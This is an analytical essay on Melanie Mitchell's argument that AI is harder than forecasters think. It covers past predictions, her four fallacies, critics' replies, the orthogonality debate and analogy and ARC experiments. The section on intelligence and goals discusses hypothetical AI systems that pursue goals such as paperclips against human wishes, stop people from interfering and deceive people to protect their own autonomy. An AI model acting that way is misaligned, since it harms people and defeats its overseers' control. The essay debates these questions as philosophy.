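# Melanie Mitchell's argument that AI is harder than we think

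## Mitchell's case and the record of failed AI forecasts

Melanie Mitchell is an American computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, a complex systems research centre in New Mexico. As a doctoral student in the 1980s, she wrote a program that makes analogies, supervised by Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. In *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, Mitchell (2021) argued that researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) keep forecasting humanlike machines too early because they misjudge what intelligence is. She traced the error to four fallacies about the step from narrow skills to general ones, which tasks are hard, the words people use for machines, and the role of the body.

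An *AI spring* is a period of high hopes and high funding, and an *AI winter* is the period of disappointment and funding cuts that follows. *Narrow intelligence* is skill at one kind of task, such as chess. *General intelligence* is the ability to handle the wide range of tasks people can, and forecasts of "human-level AI" are roughly forecasts of a machine that has it. The spring in which Mitchell wrote began around 2010 with *deep learning*, which trains many-layered networks of simple computing units ("neural networks") on large amounts of data. A *large language model* (LLM) is a neural network that developers train to predict text and then, usually, to follow instructions. *Reasoning models*, which arrived after the paper, are LLMs that developers train further to write out long intermediate steps before they answer.

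Mitchell's main technical complaint about deep learning is *shortcut learning*, in which a network gets right answers from statistical patterns in the data without learning the concept its builders meant to teach. She thinks machines lack *common sense*, her term for both basic knowledge of objects, causes and other agents and the ability to use it in new situations.

### The 2019 book

The paper grew out of Mitchell's book for general readers, *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019). The book opens at Google's headquarters in May 2014, where Hofstadter told about twenty of the company's AI engineers that he was "terrified". He feared that creativity and emotion would prove easy to produce with a "bag of tricks", not that machines would turn hostile. A program called EMI had already composed a mazurka that many listeners at a leading music school, including faculty,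 mistook for real Chopin. His alarm baffled the engineers, several of whom expected human-level AI within 30 years. Mitchell had thought it would take more than a century. She left wondering whether she had underestimated the technology, and the book is her attempt to find out.

Its last part is called "The Barrier of Meaning", a phrase from the mathematician Gian-Carlo Rota, who wondered whether AI would ever "crash the barrier of meaning". In a 2018 opinion piece quoted in Fudzilla's *AI has hit a learning barrier*, Mitchell wrote that this was still the most important question. She uses "meaning" to refer to an understanding of the situations one is in. Most of her examples are systems that perform well until something exposes their lack of this understanding.

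*Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature*, the Christian Science Monitor's review of Mitchell's book, retells the story of a network that a graduate student had apparently trained to pick out photographs containing animals. The network had learned to detect blurry backgrounds, because nature photographers focus on the animal. This is a very simple case of shortcut learning. Kassan describes other failures in *Ten Years Away*, a review for *Skeptic* magazine. Researchers altered a picture of a school bus by amounts too small to see, and a network labelled it an ostrich. Networks also confidently labelled television static. Microsoft's CaptionBot was shown a photograph of a woman in camouflage with a dog, a suitcase and a "Welcome Home" balloon, which a person would immediately recognise as a soldier's homecoming. It produced only an excuse about being under the weather.

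Mitchell said that general AI was "far" off, with no superintelligence "anywhere on the horizon". Kassan also quotes her take-home message that people overestimate advances in AI and underestimate the complexity of their own intelligence. That message became the thesis of the paper two years later.

### The forecasts

The paper's historical evidence is a series of predictions with target dates. In the table, "open" means the target date had not arrived when Mitchell wrote the paper in mid-2021.

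| Made | Forecast | Due | Standing in mid-2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1958 | *New York Times*, on US Navy hopes for the perceptron, an early neural network: it will "walk, talk, see, write, reproduce itself" | No date | Unmet |
| 1960 | Herbert Simon, AI pioneer: machines capable of "doing any work that a man can do" | 1980 | Failed |
| 1961 | Claude Shannon, founder of information theory: something "not too far from the robot of science fiction fame" | 1971–76 | Failed |
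| 1967 | Marvin Minsky, AI pioneer: the problems of creating AI "substantially solved" | "Within a generation" | Failed |
| 2008 | Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind: human-level AI "will be passed" | Mid-2020s | Open |
| 2015–19 | Newspapers, carmakers and Elon Musk: self-driving cars in wide use | 2020 | Failed |
| 2016, 2018 | Two surveys of AI researchers: a 50% chance of human-level AI | 2040–2060 | Open |

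Mitchell places two AI winters between the forecasts. In her account, the first followed a 1969 book by Minsky and Seymour Papert on the limits of perceptrons and two harsh government reviews, one of them Britain's Lighthill report of 1973. Hopes rose again in the early 1980s with Japan's Fifth Generation project, the American military's Strategic Computing Initiative, and "expert systems", programs built from rules that human specialists supplied. Expert systems proved brittle because the specialists relied on common sense that nobody had written into the rules. When Mitchell finished her doctorate in 1990, she was advised to keep the words "artificial intelligence" off her job applications.

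Every failed forecast of general intelligence in the table dates from the 1960s or just before. The recent failures concern self-driving cars, a narrow product with a commercial deadline. The recent forecasts of general intelligence had not yet reached their target dates.

### Checking the quotations

Muehlhauser (2016), in a study for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, tracked down many early AI predictions and read them in context. He thinks writers commonly exaggerate what Simon meant, since Simon went on to say that people would keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and dealing with customers face to face. This defence is weak, because people could have a comparative advantage in some jobs even if machines were able to do all of them. Simon also wrote in 1960 that within "much less than 25 years" machines could replace "any and all human functions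 in organizations", a line the historian Thomas Haigh quotes in *There Was No 'First AI Winter'*, published in Communications of the ACM.

Shannon's one optimistic sentence about robots, however, misrepresents his views. On a 1961 panel he stressed how little computers resembled brains, and in 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came. Muehlhauser concludes that Shannon did not expect them within decades. Mitchell quotes Minsky's forecast fairly, and she wisely leaves out a more famous one that Minsky denied making. In a 1970 *Life* article, he supposedly promised a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years.

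Mitchell's paper also omits two qualifications from the 1984 warning it opens with. Drew McDermott, a computer scientist at Yale, imagined funding collapsing within five years "as autonomous vehicles fail to roll", a condition some were calling the "AI Winter". The transcript, *The Dark Ages of AI* (McDermott, Waldrop and colleagues, 1985), shows that he introduced this as a worst case and added, "I don't think this scenario is very likely to happen". The crash did come by the end of the decade, much as he had described it, as Haigh recounts in *How the AI Boom Went Bust* in Communications of the ACM.

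Haigh accepts that winter but denies the earlier one. Membership of the main American special-interest group for AI rose from 1,241 in 1973 to 3,500 in 1978, supposedly the worst years, and he suspects that the downturn mainly hurt a few elite laboratories whose members later wrote the histories. Muehlhauser found that the 1980s boom was mostly about commercial expert systems, and he knew of only three published individual forecasts of human-level AI between 1971 and 1992. That leaves one clear cycle of overconfidence about *general* intelligence before deep learning, from about 1956 to 1973, though the 1980s are still good evidence that people oversell AI products.

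The paper also quotes only part of Legg's forecast. In Despres's *Interview with Shane Legg*, the sentence continues "though many people won't accept that this has happened", and Legg expected a boom in AI around 2020. At the end of 2011 he restated the forecast as a probability distribution with a peak at 2025 and a mean of 2028, so missing the most likely year would not refute it.

### What past failures show

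In the 2018 opinion piece, Mitchell wrote that she had seen similar predictions of human-level AI fail and was certain the latest would fall short too. She is more careful in the paper, where she treats the failures as a pattern and offers the fallacies as an explanation for it.

The record of failed forecasts doesn't justify certainty about the next one. Before an event that happens only once, every forecast that has come due has failed, whether the event is a year away or a thousand. The length of the wait is still some evidence, and Laplace's rule of succession gives a crude idea of how much. After *n* years without success, the rule puts the chance of *m* further years without success at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + *m* + 1). Counting from 1956, when a summer workshop at Dartmouth College launched the field, *n* was 65 in 2021, so the chance of human-level AI within the following 20 years comes to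 1 − 66/86, or about 23%. The rule ignores everything known about computers, and its answer depends on the starting date. Still, a figure like that is a reason to doubt a confident near-term forecast, but not to rule out human-level AI in the near term.

The record is better used to test whether the forecasters had any skill. In *How We're Predicting AI*, Armstrong and Sotala (2012) collected 95 predictions and found that the most common distance to AI was 15 to 25 years. They also reported that experts did no better than laypeople, but that finding rested on a spreadsheet error. As AI Impacts' *Can AI researchers say anything useful about when strong AI will arrive?* explains, and both men accept, they had mistaken a column recording how each prediction was reached for one recording who was an expert. After the correction, the predictions still clustered, with about 36% falling 10 to 25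 years ahead. The share was 54% among people working specifically on general AI and 27% among other AI researchers.

If experts say "twenty years" regardless of the evidence, their forecasts carry little information. That removes a reason to believe AI is near, but it isn't evidence that AI is far away. The collection is also a poor sample of past errors. A cleaned version holds 65 predictions, and AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* gives their median date as 2030, so at least half could not have been proven wrong by 2021. Muehlhauser counts only five predictions from the earliest AI scientists.

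Surveys avoid relying on the most outspoken researchers, and they show a more cautious field. In a 1972 poll of 67 computer scientists, which Muehlhauser reports, 27% expected adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% later than that. By 2021 only the first group was plainly wrong. At Dartmouth's fiftieth-anniversary conference in 2006, John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", said that AI had been harder than "we thought". Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, publish the results of a vote at that conference on when machines would simulate every aspect of human intelligence. In that vote, 41% said in more than 50 years and 41% said never.

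Mitchell dates Müller and Bostrom's survey to 2016, but they ran it in 2012 and 2013. Of the 170 people who answered, 72 had attended a conference on general AI and only 29 were among the hundred most-cited authors in the field. This slant made a modest difference, since the conference group's median date for a 50% chance was 2040 and the top authors' was 2050. Researchers were not becoming more optimistic just before Mitchell's paper, either. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Horowitz (2022) reports a 2019 survey that put the 50% point at 2060. A small panel that had answered before changed its date from 2062 to 2076, but the shift is too uncertain to mean much.

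Since then, the predicted dates have moved closer. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, note that the median in the largest survey series came forward 13 years between 2022 and 2023, to 2047. That date is still about a quarter of a century away, as in so many earlier forecasts, but the shift shows that the predicted date does not always recede. They add that the field has no body of resolved forecasts for calibrating the new ones.

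AI sceptics have made forecasts too, and some were wrong. Simon's 1957 prediction that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years was thirty years early, but Hofstadter, a sceptic, also misjudged chess. In *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979), he guessed that no program would beat everyone at chess unless it had general intelligence. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion without it in 1997, and Hofstadter told the Google engineers he had been "dead wrong". Mitchell has made numerical guesses, including one that is as much an expert's hunch as Minsky's forecast that AI would be largely solved within a generation. Asked at a 2012 conference how far research on analogy had come in twenty years, she said 5% of the way to human level, without noticeable acceleration, according to the economist Robin Hanson's blog post *AI Progress Estimate*. At that rate, human level was almost 400 years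 away.

Her book also contains a forecast that is hard to score. She thought it "extremely unlikely" that machines could match people at translation and reading comprehension by learning only from online data, "with essentially no real understanding". The paper reports that by 2021 machines had outscored people on several reading tests. Mitchell replied that the tests do not measure the general ability their names suggest. She may be right, but because the forecast depends on what counts as "real understanding", almost no test score could prove it wrong.

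Shorter-term forecasts, which can be checked, have been wrong in both directions. An analysis of 64 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, published in July 2021 and cited in *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament*, found weak and inconclusive signs that forecasters had expected progress too soon. That summer, the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt asked professional forecasters to predict scores on two hard tests, one in competition mathematics and one in academic knowledge. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports that progress was faster than they predicted, and that AI experts had underestimated it by even more. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares researchers' survey forecasts with the outcomes. Programs could write simple sorting algorithms in 2021, five years ahead of the forecast, but a machine that folds laundry as well as a person, due at about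 the same time, had not appeared.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus comes out best among the critics. Muehlhauser, who had expected to side with Dreyfus's detractors, judged his 1965 attack on the AI of the day largely correct, and "for roughly the right reasons". Dreyfus argued from what the field's methods could not do rather than from a long record of broken promises, which the field, then nine years old, did not yet have.

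## The four fallacies and the replies to them

### Narrow and general intelligence

Mitchell took her first fallacy from Dreyfus, who called it the *first-step fallacy*, a term he borrowed from the philosopher Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. It is the belief that AI research has been "inching along a continuum" with general intelligence at the far end, so that any improvement, however trivial, counts as progress. Companies and journalists like to call an AI success "a first step". They said it of Deep Blue, of IBM's quiz-playing program Watson and, in slightly different words, of GPT-3, the language model OpenAI released in 2020. Dreyfus's brother Stuart, an engineer, compared the belief to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon.

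A forecaster who makes this assumption extrapolates from rising scores on narrow tasks to human-level intelligence. A monkey climbing a tree also gains height, but it can't climb past the top. Mitchell, like Dreyfus, thinks common sense is what progress on narrow tasks can't reach.

GPT-3 fits the analogy badly because it could translate, summarise and answer questions, whereas Deep Blue could only play chess. In an April 2021 comment on Mitchell's paper, the AI safety researcher Richard Ngo thought it misguided to deny that GPT-3 was a step towards general intelligence, since it could pick up a new task from a handful of examples in the prompt, an ability called *few-shot learning*. But he accepted that people underestimate the gap between tasks with almost unlimited training data, such as the video game StarCraft, and tasks with little.

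A 2021 forum post, *Review of "Why AI is Harder Than We Think"*, put GPT-3 at 1% of general intelligence and chess at 0.001%. The reviewer admits that the numbers come from a crude rule of thumb, and putting both on one scale assumes that narrow and general intelligence lie on a continuum, which Mitchell disputes. The reviewer argues more convincingly that techniques developed for one game carried over to others, which is how DeepMind got so quickly from AlphaGo, its Go program, to MuZero, which also plays Atari video games.

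Mitchell put her claim more cautiously in a talk at a Santa Fe Institute workshop in March 2021. *Foundations of Intelligence in Natural and Artificial Systems* (Millhouse, Moses and Mitchell, 2021) summarises her as saying that narrow and general intelligence may differ significantly, and that advances in one may not apply to the other. This is compatible with GPT-3 being a real step towards general intelligence. Dreyfus's definition makes it a fallacy only to count *every* improvement as progress, and leaves open which ones count. To show that language models can't progress to general intelligence, Mitchell needs evidence that they lack something further training won't supply. The number of tasks they can do doesn't settle this, because the tasks may all share the same weakness.

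She has since qualified the idea that human intelligence is general. In an interview published by Riley (2026), in *Reflections on AI from Melanie Mitchell, thinking human*, she agreed with the AI researcher Yann LeCun that people often "aren't that general", and said that what generality they have comes more from living among others than from their individual minds. If so, forecasters have no fixed point called general intelligence to extrapolate to, and it is harder to say that a system with broad but uneven skills is on the wrong path.

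### Easy things and hard things

The second fallacy is to assume that the same tasks are easy or hard for machines as for people. The roboticist Hans Moravec observed in 1988 that computers could play checkers like adults but couldn't perceive or move like a one-year-old, which became known as *Moravec's paradox*. He explained that seeing and moving draw on a billion years of evolutionary experience encoded in the brain, while deliberate reasoning is only "the thinnest veneer of human thought". Minsky added that people are least aware of what their minds do best.

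Mitchell finds the fallacy in a 2016 rule of thumb from Andrew Ng, a deep-learning pioneer, who thought AI could probably automate, now or soon, any mental task that takes a typical person less than a second. But it takes people about a second to understand the photograph of the soldier's homecoming in Mitchell's book, and they can do so only because they know a great deal about soldiers, families and balloons. She also objects to DeepMind's description of Go as one of "the most challenging of domains". The psychologist Gary Marcus had answered that charades is much harder for machines, since it takes acting, language and *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what someone else is thinking. Someone who ranks tasks by how hard they are for people will see a machine beat the Go champion and expect machines to master the supposedly easier skills soon.

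The forum reviewer replies that machine-learning researchers have already taken Moravec's paradox into account. But Ng is a machine-learning researcher himself, and Mitchell says that the experts who commit the four fallacies know all of them well.

Ngo raised a more serious difficulty, which is that mathematics and physics might turn out to be easy for machines, as chess and Go did. Mitchell half agrees, because her paper lists "solving complex mathematical problems" with chess, Go and translation among the things that have proved relatively easier. She may have had routine mathematics in mind. Her example on The Jim Rutt Show in 2021 (*Transcript of Currents 036*) was symbolic integration, a standard calculus task that software had handled for decades. Another commenter objected to Ngo that chess and Go are finite games while mathematics is open-ended. But Moravec's paradox doesn't imply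 that machines will struggle with open-ended mathematics, and his account of reasoning as a thin veneer suggests that they should be able to prove theorems before they can do housework. AI's successes in mathematics since 2021 therefore don't refute Mitchell's case against the second fallacy, and they are only weak evidence that machines will soon be able to do everything else.

The paradox is a poorer guide to the tasks in between. Minsky judged how hard a skill would be for machines by how little people notice themselves using it, while Moravec judged by how long the skill had been evolving. Both criteria make walking and seeing hard, but they differ on language, which people produce without knowing how and which evolved recently. Mitchell followed Minsky and listed carrying on a conversation among the hardest challenges for machines. After several years of fluent chatbots, Moravec's version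 looks like the better guide. Mitchell also listed translation among the relatively easier tasks, which is in tension with the doubts in her 2019 book, though "relatively easier" doesn't imply that machines match people.

The paradox's effect on a forecast depends on what the forecaster is predicting. People can't build a machine that does everything they do until they solve the hardest task, which may be one that nobody thinks of as a task. But a machine that does research at a desk could arrive sooner than intuition suggests.

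### Wishful names

In 1976 McDermott complained about programmers who named a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND". These programmers were assuming what they ought to show. He called such names *wishful mnemonics*, and proposed renaming the loop "G0034" to see whether the programmer could still convince anyone that it performed some part of understanding.

Mitchell thinks the habit has spread through the whole field. An IBM executive said that Watson could "read" all the world's health-care texts in seconds, and AlphaGo's lead researcher said that it was only towards the end of a game that the program "thought" it would win. She considers even *learning* a wishful word, because people can usually apply what they have learned to new situations and machines often can't.

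The names of tests probably distort forecasts the most. Programs had outscored people on tests with names like "General Language Understanding Evaluation", and headlines announced that computers were getting better than humans at reading. Anyone who took the names literally would have concluded that AI had already mastered reading.

Critics dispute this point least, although Mitchell conceded on the podcast that "fallacy" may be the wrong word for it. Ngo called it true and important and added the example of "planning", because a program that searches a tree of possible moves works very differently from a person who plans in abstractions. The forum reviewer would prefer better journalists to a new vocabulary for researchers, who can translate "AlphaGo's goal" into technical terms when needed.

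LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026), in *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, doubt that the translation is so innocent. They coin the term *glosslighting* for giving a familiar word a narrow technical definition, which lets speakers benefit from the ordinary meaning and retreat to the definition when challenged. Their best example is the paper that popularised "chain-of-thought" prompting, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before its answer. The paper left open whether the network was really reasoning, but its title said that the method "Elicits Reasoning". McDermott thought programmers mainly fooled themselves. LaCroix and colleagues put more weight on the rewards for ambiguous language, which encourage it even when nobody intends to deceive.

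Mitchell's claim that such words mislead the public can be tested. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, analysed responses from 815 people in the United States. Four groups read seven or eight pages about either language models or recommendation systems, in either humanlike or plain wording. For example, one version said that nobody fully understands "how they think and make the decisions they do", while the other referred to "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions before and after reading, including whether AI would match human doctors and teachers within 10 to 20 years. The wording had little or no effect on their answers. A fifth group changed their views after reading articles warning of catastrophe, so the experiment could detect a shift.

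The question about doctors and teachers matters most here because participants had to make a forecast to answer it, and humanlike wording didn't make their forecasts noticeably bolder. But each participant read for only one session, and the plain version still included the term "deep learning", one of the names Mitchell objects to. The experiment also didn't test her other worry, that these words shape how experts think about their own systems.

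Plain wording can mislead too. *AI Wellbeing* (2025) discusses *language agents*, programs that use a language model to keep plans and memories as text and to act on them. It concludes that these agents would have beliefs and desires according to a wide range of philosophical theories, partly because one can predict their actions from the beliefs and desires written in that text. A theory that defines belief by how the human mind in particular works might not agree. If the theories that do agree are right, renaming an agent's plan "G0034" would hide something true about it. McDermott's rule survives this objection because he presumed the programmer guilty only "until proven innocent", which means that the evidence must come before the name.

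Mitchell still applies the rule to the language of AI risk. She complained to Riley about prominent people who call AI systems sentient, devious and scheming, and about politicians who make policy on that basis. These words need different kinds of evidence, though, because sentience is a claim about experience, while a claim that a system schemes can be only about its behavior. At the 2021 workshop, the philosopher Daniel Dennett urged researchers not to make humanlike AI a design goal, but he also warned, as Millhouse and colleagues report, that artificial agents would have reasons to deceive people and protect their own autonomy.

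### Intelligence and the body

The fourth fallacy, that intelligence is all in the brain, brought Mitchell the most hostile mail. She traces it to mid-twentieth-century psychology, which treated the mind as a kind of computer and the body as little more than its input and output. Simon and his colleague Allen Newell brought the idea into AI with their hypothesis that a physical system for manipulating symbols has everything general intelligence requires. The opposing view, *embodied cognition*, is that thinking depends on the body and its interactions with the world. Mitchell cites evidence that the brain's systems for thought are closely linked to those for sensation and movement, and that people understand many abstract ideas through bodily metaphors, as when they "grasp" a point.

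This fallacy leads people to base forecasts on hardware. If intelligence is computation in the brain, a forecaster can estimate how much computing the brain does and work out when machines will match it. Geoffrey Hinton, another pioneer of deep learning, noted that the brain has trillions of connections and the largest networks had only billions, but he was sure "the hardware people will fix that". Mitchell also quotes the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith, who thought a thousand trillion arithmetic operations a second were probably enough to match the brain. Carlsmith added that the right software "may be very hard to create", so his estimate alone can't be used to predict when machines will match the brain.

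Some of the replies were poor. Several critics pointed out that Stephen Hawking did brilliant physics while almost completely paralysed, but Hawking had grown up with a working body. The forum review argued that if the body does some of the computing, machines will simply need more hardware, by a factor of perhaps 2, 10 or 100. But Mitchell doesn't claim that the body does any computing. According to Millhouse and colleagues, she accepts that nothing beyond the brain is responsible for intelligence. She argues that brains learn through a body in particular surroundings, and that machines won't extract common sense from data without substantial interaction with the world. A commenter on the review gave a good reason to think so. A child can push a block, try something else, and compare the results to learn what causes what, whereas hours of video don't allow such a clean comparison.

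However, the same commenter thought that a robot or an accurate simulation would be enough, and that it needn't look human. Ngo complained that embodied cognition is a vague concept and that existing systems may already meet it. CLIP, a network that connects images with text, might qualify if the term means having concepts that draw on more than one sense, and any program that learns by trial and error from rewards might qualify if it means perceiving and acting.

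Mitchell's position on embodiment has softened. On the podcast in 2021 she said that humanlike AI might be impossible without a body to ground its concepts. A later Santa Fe Institute workshop that she helped organise, *Embodied, Situated, and Grounded Intelligence*, posed this as a question. By March 2026 she told Riley that she was "agnostic" about whether intelligence needs a body, though she was certain that having one makes learning more efficient. The change matters for forecasts because developers can make up for inefficient learning with more data and computing power, as long as these last, but they couldn't make up for the lack of a body if intelligence required one.

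### Intelligence and goals

Mitchell also uses the fourth fallacy against an argument about AI risk. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle be combined with almost any final goal. His best-known example is a superintelligent machine whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up the Earth's resources doing it. Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard AI textbook, imagines a climate-control system that restores carbon dioxide levels by eliminating people. Mitchell objects that these machines are supposed to be superintelligent yet lack basic common sense, and that nothing in psychology or neuroscience suggests that "pure rationality" can exist apart from emotions and culture.

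Mitchell is wrong about common sense. A machine that wanted to seize the world's steel would have to understand people very well, if only to stop them from interfering. It would know that its makers didn't want this, but it would have no reason to care. Dung makes the general point in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that a superintelligence could excel at writing ethics papers and still be motivated only by paperclips. Mitchell's reading is somewhat understandable, because Russell's climate system does sound like a machine that has misunderstood an order.

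The thesis doesn't depend on pure rationality either. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean only skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends, and he allows that a fully rational agent might need something more. He also claims only that such minds are logically possible. Facts about humans can't refute that, since human minds may be a small cluster among the possible ones.

Müller and Cannon offer a more careful version of Mitchell's complaint, arguing that the case for AI risk uses "intelligence" in two senses. A machine that escapes human control would need *general* intelligence, which includes the ability to ask whether one's goals make sense. Only *instrumental* intelligence, the ability to achieve whatever goals one has, is compatible with any goal.

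Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, answers that both steps need only instrumental intelligence. A paperclip maximiser could ask whether preserving ecosystems would be a better goal, but it would have to judge by the goal it already has, and switching would usually mean fewer paperclips. Häggström allows for exceptions, such as a more powerful machine that threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser changes its goal. This is a good answer for a machine with one clearly defined goal, but Mitchell doubts that a generally intelligent machine would be like that.

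Dung says a refutation would have to show that having or learning certain abilities depends on having particular final goals, and leaves open whether this is true of the wide range of real-world skills a superintelligence would need. Mitchell's workshop talk contains a possible example of such a dependence. Human learning depends on curiosity, on watching where other people look, and on aims such as cooperation and imitation, and she suggested that any general intelligence might need some of these. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues similarly that evolved intelligence is always value-laden, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive. Machines didn't evolve this way, so the conclusion doesn't automatically apply to them. Even a curious, cooperative machine could have terrible goals. Ngo pointed out that sociopaths have emotions, common sense and a sense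 of self, but nobody would want them to have superhuman intelligence.

The dispute also has a formal version. Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends a narrower form of the thesis partly by appeal to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an intelligent agent that can have essentially any goal. *Lies, Damned Lies, and the Orthogonality Thesis* replies that AIXI's performance depends on which abstract computer interprets its actions, that this computer serves as a kind of body, and that a bad choice of computer makes AIXI perform arbitrarily badly. This is a reason to think that intelligence can't be measured apart from a body, but a much weaker reason to think that intelligence restricts goals.

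Mitchell's evidence works better against the stronger claim that intelligence and goals are uncorrelated. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* points out that many readers take "orthogonal" to mean this, which would make it extremely unlikely that an AI's goals match human ones. What is true of human minds may be some guide to which machines people are likely to build. Mitchell wrote in Quanta Magazine's *What Does It Mean to Align AI With Human Values?* in December 2022 that a generally intelligent system's goals probably "could not be easily inserted" and would have to develop through its own social and cultural upbringing. That would make a single-minded paperclip maximiser unlikely, but it would also give developers less control over their machines' goals, which is what people who worry about AI risk fear.

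### Later dates or wider uncertainty

None of the four fallacies implies a date for general AI. Mitchell said on The Jim Rutt Show that she thinks intelligent machines are quite possible, and she repeated an estimate from her book that general AI is a hundred Nobel prizes away. That is a distance in discoveries, and nobody knows how fast they will come.

How much forecasters should revise their dates depends on what they based them on. Someone who reached an early date by extrapolating benchmark scores should choose a later one on learning how little the benchmarks test, while someone who had already allowed for missing common sense has less to correct. The fourth fallacy would have pushed dates back the most if machines had to learn through bodies in the physical world, but it is the one Mitchell has become agnostic about.

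The title of her paper makes a stronger claim, that AI is *harder* than people think, which is true only if the errors mostly make AI look easier than it is. Mitchell argues that they do, because people don't notice most of their own thinking and so leave it off the list of things a machine must be able to do. This is a good argument if machines have to reproduce that hidden work. When Rutt suggested to her that AI might not need to resemble people at all, she replied that machines that operate among people, such as self-driving cars, need a deep understanding of human motives. Her argument does favour later dates for those machines, but if a machine could reach the same results in some other way, the argument supports only a wider range of dates, including some earlier ones.

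## Experiments on whether AI models form humanlike abstractions

Mitchell has spent much of her career studying the ability to form abstractions and use them in analogies, which is one thing language models might lack. An *abstraction* is a general idea drawn from particular cases, and an *analogy* applies it to a case that looks different. In her view, people rely on both whenever they meet a new situation, so these abilities are a large part of common sense. They are also easier to test than common sense as a whole, because a simple puzzle can require a new abstraction without requiring much knowledge of the world.

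### Letter-string analogies

Copycat, the program Mitchell wrote as a doctoral student, solved a kind of puzzle that Hofstadter had devised. If *abc* becomes *abd*, what does *ijk* become? Most people answer *ijl*, because they see the change as "replace the last letter with the next one in the alphabet". "Replace the last letter with *d*" fits the example equally well and gives *ijd*, but it seems too literal. In a harder version, the starting string is *iijjkk*. Changing only the last letter gives *iijjkl*, but treating each pair as a single letter gives the more natural answer, *iijjll*. Hofstadter and Mitchell called this kind of adjustment *conceptual slippage*.

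In *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022) gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and 57 undergraduates. GPT-3 beat the average student on most types of problem. It also beat 40 students at filling in the missing entry in a three-by-three grid of digits, a puzzle the psychologists had invented so that GPT-3 couldn't have seen it in training. They concluded that GPT-3 had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy.

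The letter puzzles still used the ordinary alphabet, which is common in the training data. Hodel and West (2023), in *Response*, shuffled the alphabet, and GPT-3 did worse. Lewis and Mitchell (2024), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, then ran a fuller test with about 260 people. They moved between 2 and 20 letters, or replaced the letters with symbols, and showed the solver the new order. In an alphabet that begins *a u c d e*, *aucd* becomes *auce*. On the simplest problems, with ordinary and altered alphabets pooled, people got 75% right, GPT-3 49% and GPT-4 45%. People did about as well with the altered alphabets as with the ordinary one, while the models' scores fell, most sharply with symbols. People got only 26% of the hardest problems right.

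In *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*, Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) had already replied to Hodel and West and to an earlier paper by Lewis and Mitchell with similar results. They attributed the models' errors to trouble with counting, because a solver with a shuffled alphabet has to work out each letter's position in a list, which language models were known to do badly. When they let GPT-4 write and run code, it matched people. But they had told the plain GPT-4 to give only its answer, while the version with code also wrote out its reasoning, so either the code or the written reasoning could explain the improvement. Lewis and Mitchell also found that the models could usually name the next letter in an altered alphabet. Still, if GPT-4 could solve the puzzles with a tool and space for intermediate steps, it had the ability to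 make these analogies.

Counting doesn't explain two other results. When Lewis and Mitchell moved the empty cell in the digit puzzles from its usual bottom-right corner, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 81% to 48%, although it could identify where the empty cell was. People scored 72% on the original puzzles and 77% on the altered ones. In a test where the solver picks which of two stories is analogous to a third, GPT-4 was right 89% of the time when the correct story came first and 61% when it came second, according to Webb's own data. Both results are good evidence that these models were fragile, but the models are old, and Lewis and Mitchell tested no reasoning models.

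### ARC and ConceptARC

The AI researcher François Chollet published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and in every pair the same hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver must infer the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right. For example, the rule might be to extend a diagonal line from an object to the edge of the grid. Chollet meant the puzzles to require only what people know from birth or early childhood about objects, small numbers and simple geometry. He left out language so that memorised text would be little help.

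Machines did badly at first. The winner of a 2020 contest solved 21% of the hidden puzzles by searching through combinations of 142 hand-written grid operations, and in 2023 language models typically scored 10% to 12%. Beger, Yi and colleagues (2025) report in *Distinguishing Performance From Competence in Evaluations of Humanlike Abstract Reasoning* that the best entry in the 2024 contest reached about 54%. Soon afterwards, an early version of o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 76% at a low-effort setting and 88% at a high-effort one, on a different hidden set. People average 64% on a somewhat easier public set.

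The original puzzles are now called ARC-AGI-1. Chollet and colleagues followed them with a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, and the ARC Prize Foundation released the interactive ARC-AGI-3 in 2026. A high score on one set doesn't imply a high score on the next. In a side test by Beger and colleagues, GPT-5.2 got about 79% on public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and 23% on ARC-AGI-2. Newer models have since overtaken GPT-5.2.

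A solver can get one puzzle right without grasping the concept behind it. Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell therefore wrote simpler puzzles for *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023) and grouped them under 16 concepts, such as "inside and outside" and "same and different". Each concept has ten puzzles with three test grids each, for a total of 480 test grids. One "same and different" puzzle keeps only the objects that share a shape, and another keeps only the lines that share a direction. A program that gets nearly all 30 grids right for a concept has probably grasped it.

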